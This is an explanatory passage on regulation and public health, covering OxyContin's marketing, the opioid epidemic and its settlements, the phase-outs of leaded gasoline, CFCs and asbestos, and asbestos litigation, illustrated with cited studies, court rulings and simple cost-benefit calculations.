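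### Was it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of the FDA point to Curtis Wright, who led the agency's medical review of OxyContin and was working for Purdue about three years after the drug's approval. His move looks bad but does not show that Purdue influenced the label. FDA officials called the label's wording "unfortunate" and said it reflected what they knew at the time.

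Critics of the DEA say that drug companies helped to weaken it. The Justice Department Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), which covers 2010 to 2017, found that the agency had been slow to respond and had not made proper use of its data or its strongest powers. Many critics blamed an industry-backed 2016 law that made it harder to suspend a company's licence immediately, but Press Herald reports that most of the fall in these suspensions came before the law passed.

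The pain societies and the hospital commission, which took the industry's money, are the clearest cases of capture. The DEA's failures came at least as much from poor data and the lack of a way to estimate medical need as from capture. The institutions also relied on one another. Doctors trusted the label, hospitals followed the pain standards, and the DEA based its quotas partly on the resulting sales. Purdue could therefore influence several decisions without controlling any of the agencies.

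### States that required triplicate forms

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much OxyContin contributed to overdose deaths by comparing states where the drug sold well with states where an old rule had limited its sales. In 1996, California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to write Schedule II prescriptions on triplicate forms, with one copy going to a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and the scrutiny. Purdue's focus groups before the launch showed that doctors in these states would seldom prescribe OxyContin, and the researchers who ran the groups recommended marketing it only in other states.

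The triplicate states had higher overdose death rates before 1996, so comparing death rates after the launch would understate the drug's effect. The study instead compared changes. If N is the average death rate in states without triplicate forms and T the rate in states with them, the estimated effect is

(N after − N before) − (T after − T before).

This assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without OxyContin, as they had from 1983 to 1995. The study found these differences for states without the forms:

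| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

The estimates imply that, over the whole period, these states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths and 45% fewer opioid overdose deaths if they had required triplicate forms when OxyContin was launched.

Several checks support the result. In 2000, states without triplicate forms received over 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as states with them. Supplies of hydrocodone, an opioid the forms did not then cover, were nearly identical in the two groups. Michigan and Indiana had dropped their forms in 1994, and their overdose deaths later rose about as fast as in states that had never used them. Alpert and colleagues conclude that marketing, rather than a lasting habit of cautious prescribing, explains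 most of the difference.

That conclusion is less certain than the difference in deaths, because it depends heavily on two states and the study had no data on Purdue's early marketing in each state. The later estimates are also less certain than the early ones, because illegal fentanyl spread first in the eastern United States and three of the five triplicate states are west of the Mississippi. However, adjusting for region made little difference, and deaths also grew slowly in the other two, New York and Illinois. The study did not try to measure how much pain OxyContin relieved.

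### Marketing or despair?

The economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton have argued that worsening economic and social conditions led to more "deaths of despair", meaning deaths from suicide, alcohol and drug overdoses. On this view, opioids became so deadly partly because many working-class Americans were already in trouble. Other researchers have found mixed evidence on whether economic decline increased overdoses.

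Alpert and colleagues found that suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease did not follow the same pattern as overdoses, as they should have if despair explained the difference between the two groups of states. In a rough extrapolation, they attribute 79% of the national rise in overdose death rates since 1996, including later deaths from heroin and fentanyl, to OxyContin's introduction and marketing. For white Americans aged 45 to 54, the group Case and Deaton had emphasized, they attribute about a third of the rise in deaths from all causes since 1998 to OxyContin.

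Even with a figure of 79%, despair could still matter, because the two causes can multiply each other's effects. Suppose a town would have 10 overdose deaths without either cause, and that despair alone would double that number and easy access to pills alone would triple it. Together they would raise deaths to 60. Removing the pills would prevent 40 of those deaths (67%) and removing the despair would prevent 30 (50%), so the shares add up to more than 100%. The state comparison cannot detect the effect of hardship that was equal across the whole country, but it does show that limiting the supply could have saved many lives without first solving the country's economic problems.

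### The guilty plea and the new pill

In 2001 the FDA removed the claim about abuse and added its strongest warning. Sales still rose 13% the following year. In 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin and agreed to pay about $600 million. Three executives also pleaded guilty and paid $34.5 million. According to ProMarket, Justice Department staff had recommended felony charges against them, but the department accepted misdemeanour pleas and sealed the evidence. Because the corporate conviction was against the affiliate, Purdue Pharma could keep selling to federal health programmes. OxyContin sales reached $3.1 billion in 2010. At that rate, the company's penalty equalled about ten weeks of sales.

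In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was much harder to crush or dissolve. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* (2026), a study of company documents, emphasizes the commercial motives for developing such products. The new tablet reduced abuse of OxyContin. Theodore Cicero and Matthew Ellis reported in 2015 that, in a survey of people entering treatment for opioid addiction, the share who had abused the drug in the past month fell from 45% in early 2009 to 26% in late 2012.

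Some people switched to heroin. William Evans, Ethan Lieber and Patrick Power (2019) found that heroin deaths began to climb the month after the change, and rose faster where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that each death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death. Yearly heroin deaths rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to 15,500 in 2017.

Whether such a change saves lives depends on how many users switch and how dangerous the substitute is. If a share s of users move to a drug that is m times as deadly, and the rest stop, deaths fall only if

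sm < 1.

Suppose 1,000 people misuse a pill that kills 1% of them, or ten people, each year. If a third switch to a drug that kills 3% of its users a year and the rest stop, about ten people still die. If dealers then mix in something that doubles the risk, about twenty die.

Dealers began mixing fentanyl, which is far stronger than heroin, into the heroin supply. Deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to 74,000 in 2022. States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later saw faster growth in these deaths, according to a 2021 study by David Powell and Rosalie Pacula. Fentanyl might have spread anyway, since it is cheap to make and easy to smuggle. A safer pill also prevents some people from becoming addicted, but that benefit takes longer to appear. Making treatment easy to get before changing the pill would have given existing users an alternative to heroin.

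### Patients cut off from opioids

In March 2016 the CDC, the US public health agency, advised family doctors to avoid or carefully justify raising daily opioid doses to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine or more. The guideline was voluntary and mainly concerned new treatment, but some insurers, states and clinics turned it into a fixed limit. Doctors reduced or stopped opioids for patients who had taken them for years.

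Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied 113,618 patients on stable high doses of opioids. Patients whose doctors reduced the dose had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 patients a year, compared with 5.5 among similar patients whose dose stayed the same. Patients with reduced doses also had mental health crises at more than twice the rate. Doctors may have cut doses for patients who were already in more danger, so the reductions may not have caused the whole difference. But the FDA had warned in 2019 that sudden reductions had led to serious withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide. The CDC revised its opioid prescribing guideline in 2022 and warned against using it as a rigid rule.

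### Settlements and deaths up to late 2026

Thousands of cities, counties and states sued the companies that made and sold opioids, in one of the largest mass torts (lawsuits in which many people claim injury from the same product or conduct). Settlements have passed $50 billion, according to *Imagine the Possibilities Pain Coalition and Opioid Marketing to Veterans*. In October 2026, the pharmacy chain CVS agreed to pay another $315 million to end a federal lawsuit over its opioid sales (PBS News, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026). The same month, a group of states announced a $773 million settlement with the grocery chain Albertsons, which was not yet final (Davidson, *Texas part of $773M opioid settlement with Albertsons*, 2026).

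Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its first plan would have protected its owners, the Sackler family, from further opioid lawsuits, although they had not filed for bankruptcy themselves. The Supreme Court rejected that plan in 2024 because some people with claims had not agreed to give them up. In November 2025, a judge approved a new settlement of $7.4 billion, most of it from the family. *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* (Colliander, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the same judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, which was meant to help pay for the settlement.

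Opioid settlement money will not necessarily pay for additional treatment. *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes a dispute in Washington, D.C., over using it for existing programmes, which would free tax revenue for other purposes.

Opioid deaths rose from 8,050 in 1999 to more than 80,000 in 2022. By CDC's provisional count, they then fell from about 83,000 in 2023 to 55,000 in 2024, still almost seven times the 1999 figure. Overdose deaths from all drugs kept falling, to about 73,000 in the year to August 2025. Some researchers think Chinese controls on the chemicals used to make fentanyl caused a shortage of the drug in mid-2023. Cato Institute's *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* accepts that weaker or scarcer fentanyl may have helped, but questions whether the Chinese controls explain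 so much of the decline, because illegal markets adapt to disruptions.

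## Substitutes, cost and the phase-out of lead, CFCs and asbestos

When OxyContin became harder to crush, many users switched to more dangerous drugs. Lead, CFCs and asbestos, by contrast, mostly had safer substitutes, and the price and timing of those substitutes strongly influenced when governments acted.

Suppose a firm earns $50 million a year from a chemical that does $200 million a year of damage to people's health. If nothing can replace the chemical, a ban costs the firm the whole $50 million, and it can sensibly spend much of that on resisting. If the firm can switch to a safer chemical that earns $45 million, it loses only $5 million. If it holds a patent on the safer chemical and would earn $60 million, it gains $10 million from a ban, because customers would otherwise go on buying the cheaper product. In each case

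producer's loss = profit from the old product − profit from the substitute.

The public saves $200 million in each case, minus any extra it pays for the substitute and any harm the substitute does. A substitute weakens the opposition to a phase-out and can give one industry a reason to work against another, though it leaves the victims no better organized.

### Cars that needed unleaded fuel

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within a few years. The order did not cover lead. The carmakers settled on the catalytic converter, in which platinum and similar metals turn carbon monoxide and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats these metals and stops the reaction. A single tankful of leaded fuel can ruin a converter, according to the UN Environment Programme.

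In January 1973 the EPA therefore required larger filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline from July 1974, in time for the 1975 models. The rule was meant to protect catalytic converters, and Herbert Needleman's main study of children's teeth did not appear until 1979. The car industry, which was large and well organized, now had a reason to want lead out of gasoline. General Motors had helped to found the Ethyl Corporation, but it had sold its share in 1962 and now needed unleaded fuel for its own cars.

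The EPA's first health rule, in December 1973, was more contentious. Ethyl and other companies sued, and in early 1975 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington set the rule aside by two votes to one. The full court reinstated it in March 1976, by five to four. The law let the EPA control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and Ethyl argued that this required proof of actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright answered that danger means risk, and that a smaller chance of harm is enough when the harm would be greater. This is the same reasoning as comparing p with B / H, and the ruling rejected Robert Kehoe's rule that sales should continue until someone proved an injury.

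The industry kept trying to reverse the phase-down, with attempts in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to a blog post by the Environmental Defense Fund (2011), a campaign group that opposed these attempts. The 1982 attempt backfired when the EPA reopened the rule and closed a gap in it. The first rule had limited the average lead in all the gasoline a refinery sold, so a refinery that sold half its gasoline unleaded could put twice the limit in the other half. The new rule set a limit of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline.

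### The 1985 analysis and lead credits

Drivers were undoing some of the benefit. Leaded gasoline was cheaper at the pump, and a 1983 survey found that people were putting it in about 15.5% of the cars that needed unleaded, which ruined the converters. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, an analysis by EPA economists, examined a cut to 0.10 grams per gallon by January 1986. To estimate the cost, they ran a computer model that finds the cheapest way for American refineries to meet demand. They ran it once with the old limit and once with the new one, and the difference was $608 million for 1986. They set these benefits against it:

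| Benefit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in middle-aged men | 5,897 |
| Less wear on exhausts, spark plugs and oil | 914 |
| Children's medical care and extra schooling | 600 |
| Less of the other exhaust pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |

The EPA did not rely on the blood pressure figure, because the studies behind it were new and few scientists had reviewed them. Without that figure, the benefits still exceeded the cost by about $1.3 billion. The maintenance savings alone exceeded the cost, so the rule would have been worthwhile even if lead had been harmless.

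The figure for children was very low. It counted only the 172,000 children whom the rule would keep below 25 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, at $900 each for medical care and $2,600 for extra teaching. The economists put no value on lasting damage to intelligence, or on any benefit to children who were already below 25 micrograms. Later research found that much of the IQ loss occurs below 10 micrograms.

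A later EPA review of 15 cost-benefit analyses found that the one on lead in gasoline had produced the largest gain, $6.7 billion, by supporting a much stricter standard. It strengthened the rule, rather than weakening it as environmentalists often expect of cost-benefit analysis, largely because refiners had affordable ways to raise octane (a fuel's resistance to knocking) without lead.

Refiners could also trade lead credits. Suppose refinery A can replace a gram of lead for 1 cent and refinery B for 5 cents, and each must remove a million grams. Without trading, they spend $10,000 and $50,000. If A removes two million grams and sells the extra credit to B for 3 cents a gram, they remove the same amount of lead for $20,000 instead of $60,000, and each is $20,000 better off. The EPA had allowed such trades since 1982, and in 1985 it let refiners save credits for the next two years. Schwartz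 and colleagues expected saving and trading to cut the cost by about $200 million over 1985–87. However, the scheme depended on refiners' own reports, and the EPA accused some companies of claiming cuts they had not made.

The EPA did not cut lead in gasoline to zero because some older engines seemed to need a little to protect their valves. GAO's *Air Pollution* (1986) reports that the agency put the necessary amount at 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon, and that Congress had asked about the effect on farm machinery. A complete U.S. ban on leaded gasoline for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

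### The last 117 countries

In 2002 drivers could still buy leaded gasoline in 117 countries, including every country in Africa by UNEP's count. The UN campaign brought oil companies and clean-air groups into one partnership. It paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya, which found dangerous levels of lead in children. It also published a study to counter the belief that unleaded fuel damages engines. Oil engineers helped African refineries convert. Where a local refinery refused, UNEP staff urged the government to import unleaded fuel so the refinery could no longer delay the change.

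Sub-Saharan Africa finished phasing out leaded gasoline within four years, but the remaining countries, mainly in North Africa, the Middle East and Asia, took another fifteen. Innospec, the last company making the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria's state oil company stopped producing leaded gasoline in September 2020 and spent ten months cleaning its tanks and pipes. In July 2021 the government confirmed that filling stations had stopped selling leaded gasoline.

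UNEP cites a rough extrapolation that bans on leaded petrol save 1.2 million lives and $2.4 trillion a year. The same estimate includes 58 million fewer crimes a year, a figure that depends on a disputed link between childhood lead exposure and adult violence.

Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. The usual grade contains up to about 2 grams of lead per gallon, about twenty times the 1985 limit for cars. In 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from aircraft endangers public health, and the US government and the aviation industry aim to end the use of leaded aviation fuel by 2030. Needleman and Gee note that concentrations of lead from old exhaust remain high in soils and sediments, and children can still swallow the dust.

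### Why DuPont changed sides

The first restriction on CFCs was cheap. Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use in the mid-1970s, and manufacturers could switch to butane, propane or a hand pump, often for less money. Many shoppers had given up CFC sprays before the 1978 ban took effect. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, insulating foam and the cleaning of circuit boards. Growth in those uses brought world production most of the way back to its 1974 peak by the mid-1980s.

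DuPont cut back its search for CFC substitutes around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it announced its support for international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. They would cost several times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them without regulation.

DuPont said it gave up CFCs altogether in March 1988 because the science had changed, and the timing supports this. Others point to profit, since CFCs were an ageing product that brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue, and few rivals could match its research on replacements. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont used regulation to move the market towards products in which it had an advantage. A third explanation is that DuPont expected strict rules in the United States and wanted foreign competitors to face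 the same ones.

Substitutes probably made it affordable for DuPont to phase out CFCs, and the new evidence then determined when it decided to do so. Profit alone is a poor explanation, because a company that stood to gain from a phase-out should have asked for one sooner, and DuPont opposed dramatic cuts until March 1988. Nor does the science alone explain why DuPont accepted limits in 1986, before anyone knew what had caused the ozone hole.

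Governments also had an economic reason to phase out CFCs. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives EPA estimates that the 1987 treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. Had the United States acted alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. Few environmental treaties offer a major country such large benefits for cuts that would be worth making alone.

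### How the Montreal Protocol works

Each government limits its country's consumption, which the treaty defines for each group of chemicals as

the sum of (production + imports − exports) × ozone-depleting potential.

Ozone-depletion potential compares a chemical's effect on ozone with that of an equal mass of CFC-11. CFC-113 has a value of 0.8, so 125 tonnes of it count the same as 100 tonnes of CFC-11, and a country can start with whichever is cheaper to replace. The original schedule froze consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and to 50% from 1998.

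A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have attracted the factories that members were closing. To prevent this, members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and later stopped exporting to them. As more countries joined, those still outside lost more of their suppliers and customers.

The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, but in 1987 China and India still would not join. They had used few CFCs and were about to sell refrigerators to hundreds of millions of people. In 1990 richer governments set up a fund to pay the additional cost of switching, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion, and every country in the UN now belongs to the treaty.

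Members can also tighten the limits on a chemical already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind all members without further ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The voting procedure let governments start with a 50% cut they could accept and strengthen it as substitutes improved.

The first substitutes for CFCs also warmed the climate. HFC-134a, which replaced a CFC in refrigerators and car air conditioners, does not harm ozone, but a tonne of it warms the climate about 1,500 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide over a century. The CFC it replaced was several times worse, so the switch still helped the climate. But demand for cooling was growing fast, and in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to cut HFCs by 80–85% over the next three decades.

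### The CFC-11 that should not have been there

By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues could check this from the air itself. If B is the amount in the atmosphere and τ the average number of years before sunlight destroys it, then

emissions = yearly change in B + B / τ.

The atmosphere held roughly 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11, which has an average atmospheric lifetime of about 52 years, so sunlight was destroying about 108,000 tonnes a year. The total was falling by only about half that amount because new emissions, mostly leaks from old foam and refrigerators, replaced the rest. These leaks should have shrunk slowly, but Montzka's team reported in 2018 that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about 50% after 2012. Shifting air currents explained part of the slowdown, but emissions had also risen by about 13,000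 tonnes a year.

Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then visited Chinese foam makers, several of whom said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China. They could not locate the rest because much of the world is too far from any monitoring station. The Chinese government stepped up inspections and closed illegal plants, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their earlier level.

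The episode did little lasting damage to the ozone layer. By 2025, ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica had fallen about a third of the way from their peak to their level before the ozone hole appeared. That year, Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues reported that ozone recovery, by season and altitude, matched the pattern expected from the decline in these chemicals, and that natural variation was very unlikely to explain it.

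### The American asbestos ban that failed

Asbestos had hundreds of uses, and a substitute that worked in one might fail in another. Glass fibre could insulate a pipe, but a brake lining has to grip under intense heat. The EPA began work on a ban in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 ordered nearly all asbestos products off the market in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 if it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450–800 million.

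In 1991 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down most of the ban. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA had to use the "least burdensome" requirement that would give adequate protection. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, found that the agency had compared a complete ban only with no further regulation. He held that it should have started with milder measures, such as labels or stricter workplace rules, and worked out the costs and benefits of each.

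The court also objected to the cost of banning particular products:

| Product | Lives saved in 13 years | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Cement pipe | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $7–8 million |

The whole ban cost much less per life saved than banning these products did, about $2–5 million on average. In 1985 the EPA's guidelines suggested valuing a life at between $400,000 and $7 million, and its economists had used $1 million for lead. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved, and the judges found the EPA's evidence on them impressive. Most new cars already had asbestos-free disc brakes. But older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and a study the EPA had commissioned suggested that asbestos-free replacements might not stop those cars as safely.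 The agency had not estimated how many people might die in crashes as a result, or weighed the cancer risk from making PVC pipe, the most likely substitute for asbestos pipe.

These were fair criticisms, but the court's approach to time worked both for and against a ban. It complained that the EPA had counted benefits only to 2000, although a worker who started at twenty would remain at risk for decades after that. A longer period would have shown more lives saved. The court also wanted the agency to discount each life from the year of the illness instead of the year of exposure. At 3% a year, a death prevented thirty years from now counts as

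1 / 1.03³⁰ ≈ 0.41

of a death prevented today, and at 7% it counts as 0.13. The longer a disease stays latent, the less its prevention is worth on this method.

Bans on a few paper and felt products survived, along with a ban on new uses. The EPA never again used the old law to prohibit a chemical already on the market, according to Rothschild (2024). Officials and campaigners spent decades arguing over why the broader ban had failed, and some blamed the requirement to justify it on cost-benefit grounds.

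### The 2024 rule

Congress dropped the "least burdensome" test in 2016, and the EPA now decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. In March 2024 it banned the remaining known uses of chrysotile (white asbestos), the only type that companies still imported. The EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024) describes the hardest of these uses to end. Eight plants, with about a third of the country's capacity to make chlorine and caustic soda, still used asbestos sheets to keep those products apart while an electric current split salt water.

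Converting the plants would cost $2.8–3.4 billion, but newer equipment uses less electricity, and the EPA expected the companies to convert eventually anyway. At a 3% discount rate, it estimated that the rule's net effect on the industry would range from a cost of $7 million a year to a saving of $1 million. At 7%, the net cost was $34–43 million a year. The EPA valued the cancers it could count as prevented at only about $3,000 to $6,000 a year, because few workers were still exposed and it lacked data for several uses. With those figures, the rule would have had little chance of surviving under the 1991 ruling, though cleaner air from lower electricity use might add millions of dollars a year in benefits. The plants have 5, 8 or 12 years from May 2024 to finish converting, according to AIHA's *Asbestos Part 1 Chrysotile Regulation Summary*.

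The EPA considered rewriting the rule in 2025 but dropped the plan that July (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025). Chemical trade associations challenged the rule in court as too strict, while a union and several health groups challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the same New Orleans court dismissed every challenge. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), Judge Engelhardt held that none of the challengers had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members. He did not decide whether the rule was lawful, but noted that another panel of the court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule.

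The ban was therefore in force in December 2026. It does not cover asbestos already in buildings (Gelman, 2026, *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*). Olin, one of the few companies still affected, had dropped its own lawsuit but was asking the EPA for two more years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule*.

More than 50 countries have banned asbestos, but the world still used about 930,000 tons in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2000. The US Geological Survey (USGS) expects demand to continue, especially for roofing sheets and cement pipe in Asia. USGS (2022) lists Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil as the main producers in 2021. Brazil's highest court has ruled asbestos mining unconstitutional, yet by September 2025 the country's one producer had not agreed a closure plan with the authorities. The USGS figure for Russian production fell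 from about 700,000 tonnes in 2021 to 310,000 in 2025. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026) notes how sudden the drop was. Such an abrupt change may be due as much to the data as to a decline in mining.

### Entrenchment and delay

Suppose manufacturers sell a million machines a year that need a harmful chemical, and each machine lasts twenty years and costs $500 to convert. Converting every machine in use would cost $1 billion if the government acted after two years and $10 billion if it acted after twenty. The cost then stops growing, because old machines wear out as fast as new ones are sold. Delay is therefore most expensive early on, while the number of machines in use is still growing and the evidence of harm is usually weakest.

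A rule that covers only new machines avoids the cost of converting old ones, but exposure then takes twenty years to fade. The United States took roughly this approach with lead. New cars needed unleaded fuel from 1975, while old ones could keep using leaded. The 1991 asbestos ruling suggests that a rule limited to asbestos brakes on new vehicles might have survived in court.

Jobs and political support can keep growing after the number of machines has levelled off. The Russian city of Asbest is named after asbestos and still depends on its mine. Russia and a few other countries have repeatedly blocked a proposal to add chrysotile asbestos to a UN treaty, although the listing would only require exporters to obtain the importing country's informed consent.

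Cost does not fully explain the use of lead in gasoline. Needleman and Gee note that an alcohol additive worked as well as lead in 1925 but offered its makers less profit. By 1985, a new limit on lead would have saved American motorists more on maintenance than it would have cost refiners, yet the lead industry still fought it. The industry stood to lose its product, and most drivers did not know they would each save about $17 a year.

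Asbestos is the opposite case, because American companies gave it up without a general ban. Consumption had fallen by more than 90% from its 1973 peak before the EPA issued its 1989 rule, and it kept falling after the court struck down most of the rule. Better substitutes and workplace limits contributed, but tens of thousands of injured workers were also suing manufacturers.

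## Lawsuits over asbestos and tobacco

Mass tort suits, like those over asbestos, can win compensation for injured people and make companies expect to pay for similar conduct in future. They also let the claimants' lawyers demand a company's internal files, a process called discovery.

Suppose that proving a dust causes a disease costs $2 million, and that each victim could win $50,000. No victim would sue alone. But an American lawyer can represent 1,000 of them for a contingency fee, often a third of their winnings and nothing if they lose. If they win $50 million, the lawyer collects about $16.7 million, far more than the evidence cost. The fee partly solves the problem Mancur Olson described, because it gives one person a large private reason to organize the group. In Steven Shavell's terms, the fee raises q, the chance that anyone sues, but not y, the firm's total assets, so a company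 that has injured enough people will still run out of money.

### What a claimant must prove

A claimant usually has to show that the product can cause the disease, that it caused this particular case, that the defendant supplied it, and that the defendant did something wrong, such as failing to warn. The long delay between exposure and illness makes all of this harder to prove, because witnesses die, employers throw away records and companies close. Claimants must also sue before a legal deadline, typically a year or two after the injury. *Asbestos Litigation* (RAND, 2005) explains that many state courts at first counted from the worker's first exposure. Under that rule, the deadline passed decades before workers fell ill. Many states later counted from when the victim discovered the injury or should have discovered it.

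When a disease has several possible causes, plaintiffs also struggle to prove which one made them ill. Civil courts ask whether the defendant's product more likely than not caused the illness, which means a probability above 50%. A product that multiplies a risk by R causes (R − 1) / R of the cases among people exposed to it, so R must be greater than 2 to meet that standard.

If smoking multiplies the risk of heart disease by 1.7, it causes 0.7 / 1.7, or 41%, of the heart disease among smokers. Out of 1,000 smokers with heart disease, about 410 would be ill because they smoked, but none of them could win in court on these figures alone. Lung cancer cases are easier to prove, since smokers have about ten times the usual risk, but a company can still point out that non-smokers get lung cancer too.

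Mesothelioma is a signature disease, one so closely tied to a single cause that a diagnosis is strong evidence of that cause. Asbestos is its only demonstrated cause, although doctors cannot trace every case to an exposure. Smoking has no signature disease that is nearly as common among its victims as mesothelioma is among people harmed by asbestos. Like smokers, asbestos workers with lung cancer cannot rely on the diagnosis to show the cause, and defendants often blame their cigarettes.

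### Clarence Borel's case

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. At the end of a day he blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls", but he and his workmates believed that it dissolved in the lungs. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in 1969 and found mesothelioma the next year. Borel sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial. A jury set the damages at $79,436, and the six companies still in the case appealed.

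The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. Judge Wisdom (1973) rejected this in *Borel v. Fibreboard*, holding that a manufacturer must know what an expert would know about its product and must test it. The companies' own expert witness had testified that asbestosis was common knowledge in the 1930s, yet none of the companies had tested the product's effect on insulation workers or warned them. Wisdom also held that workers had a right to decide whether to take the risk, even if the insulation was useful enough to justify selling it.

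The companies also relied on a 1945 survey of insulators in Navy shipyards, which found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95% of those men had done the job for less than ten years, and asbestosis usually takes longer than that to show. In 1965 Irving Selikoff's team examined 1,522 members of an insulators' union and found signs of asbestosis in almost half. Over 90% of those with more than forty years in the trade had abnormal lungs.

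No test could show which company's fibres had made Borel ill. Judge Wisdom reasoned that each exposure adds to the damage, so the jury could find that every company had caused some of it. A company that could not show which part of the damage it had caused owed the whole sum, under a rule called joint and several liability. If six companies together owe $60,000 and five go bankrupt, the sixth owes all $60,000.

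In Borel's case, the evidence that the dangers were known early came mainly from published research. In the late 1970s lawyers obtained the letters of Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos company Raybestos-Manhattan. In 1935 Simpson had written to Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's lawyer, that "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are", and Brown had agreed. Letters like these helped later claimants win punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation to punish the defendant.

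### Growth in claims and the Manville bankruptcy

More than 20,000 people had sued over asbestos by the early 1980s. RAND estimates that by the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had made claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organizations. Law firms X-rayed workers near their workplaces and filed claims in large groups. Companies often settled a whole group, including the weak claims, because this was cheaper than fighting each claim. By 1995, ten law firms represented three-quarters of the new claimants against the main defendants.

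Johns-Manville, by then called Manville, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. It could still pay its ordinary debts, but it faced about 16,500 asbestos suits and expected tens of thousands more. According to the Los Angeles Times (1994), it was the first company to create a fund for mass injury claims through Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a firm keep operating while it reorganizes. The fund, a trust that opened in 1988, received cash, insurance money, bonds and a majority of the company's stock. Claimants could then seek money only from the trust, and the company went on selling building materials.

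The trust ran short of money within two years. Lederer (2005), one of its officers, told the Senate that huge, unexpected numbers of claims forced it to cut payments sharply in 1990 and again in 2001. In 2025 it was paying 5.1% of a claim's value, according to Drugwatch, a consumer website. For a mesothelioma claim that the trust values at $350,000, that is about $18,000. A worker who breathed the same dust but fell ill in 1989 could expect the full value. Motley Rice, a law firm that represents victims, says the trust has paid over $5 billion to more than a million people.

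In 1994 Congress wrote a version of the Manville arrangement into bankruptcy law. Each new trust needs the votes of 75% of current asbestos claimants and a representative for people who have not yet fallen ill. GAO's *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011) counts 60 trusts, with about $37 billion in assets. By the end of 2010 they had paid 3.3 million claims, worth $17.5 billion. These claims came from far fewer people, because one worker can claim from several trusts. The median trust paid 25% of a claim's value.

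Other companies tried to settle with future victims without going bankrupt, but the Supreme Court rejected two such agreements, in 1997 and 1999. In the 1997 case, the Court explained that people who are already ill want generous payments now, while healthy people who have breathed asbestos need a fund that will last, so the same representatives could not bargain fairly for both. Committed harm therefore makes a final settlement very hard to reach, because many of the people it must cover do not yet know they are victims.

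### Where the money went

RAND estimates that defendants and insurers spent about $70 billion on asbestos claims through 2002:

| | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants, after their legal costs | 30 | 42% |
| Claimants' lawyers and other legal costs | 19 | 27% |
| Defendants' and insurers' legal costs | 21 | 31% |

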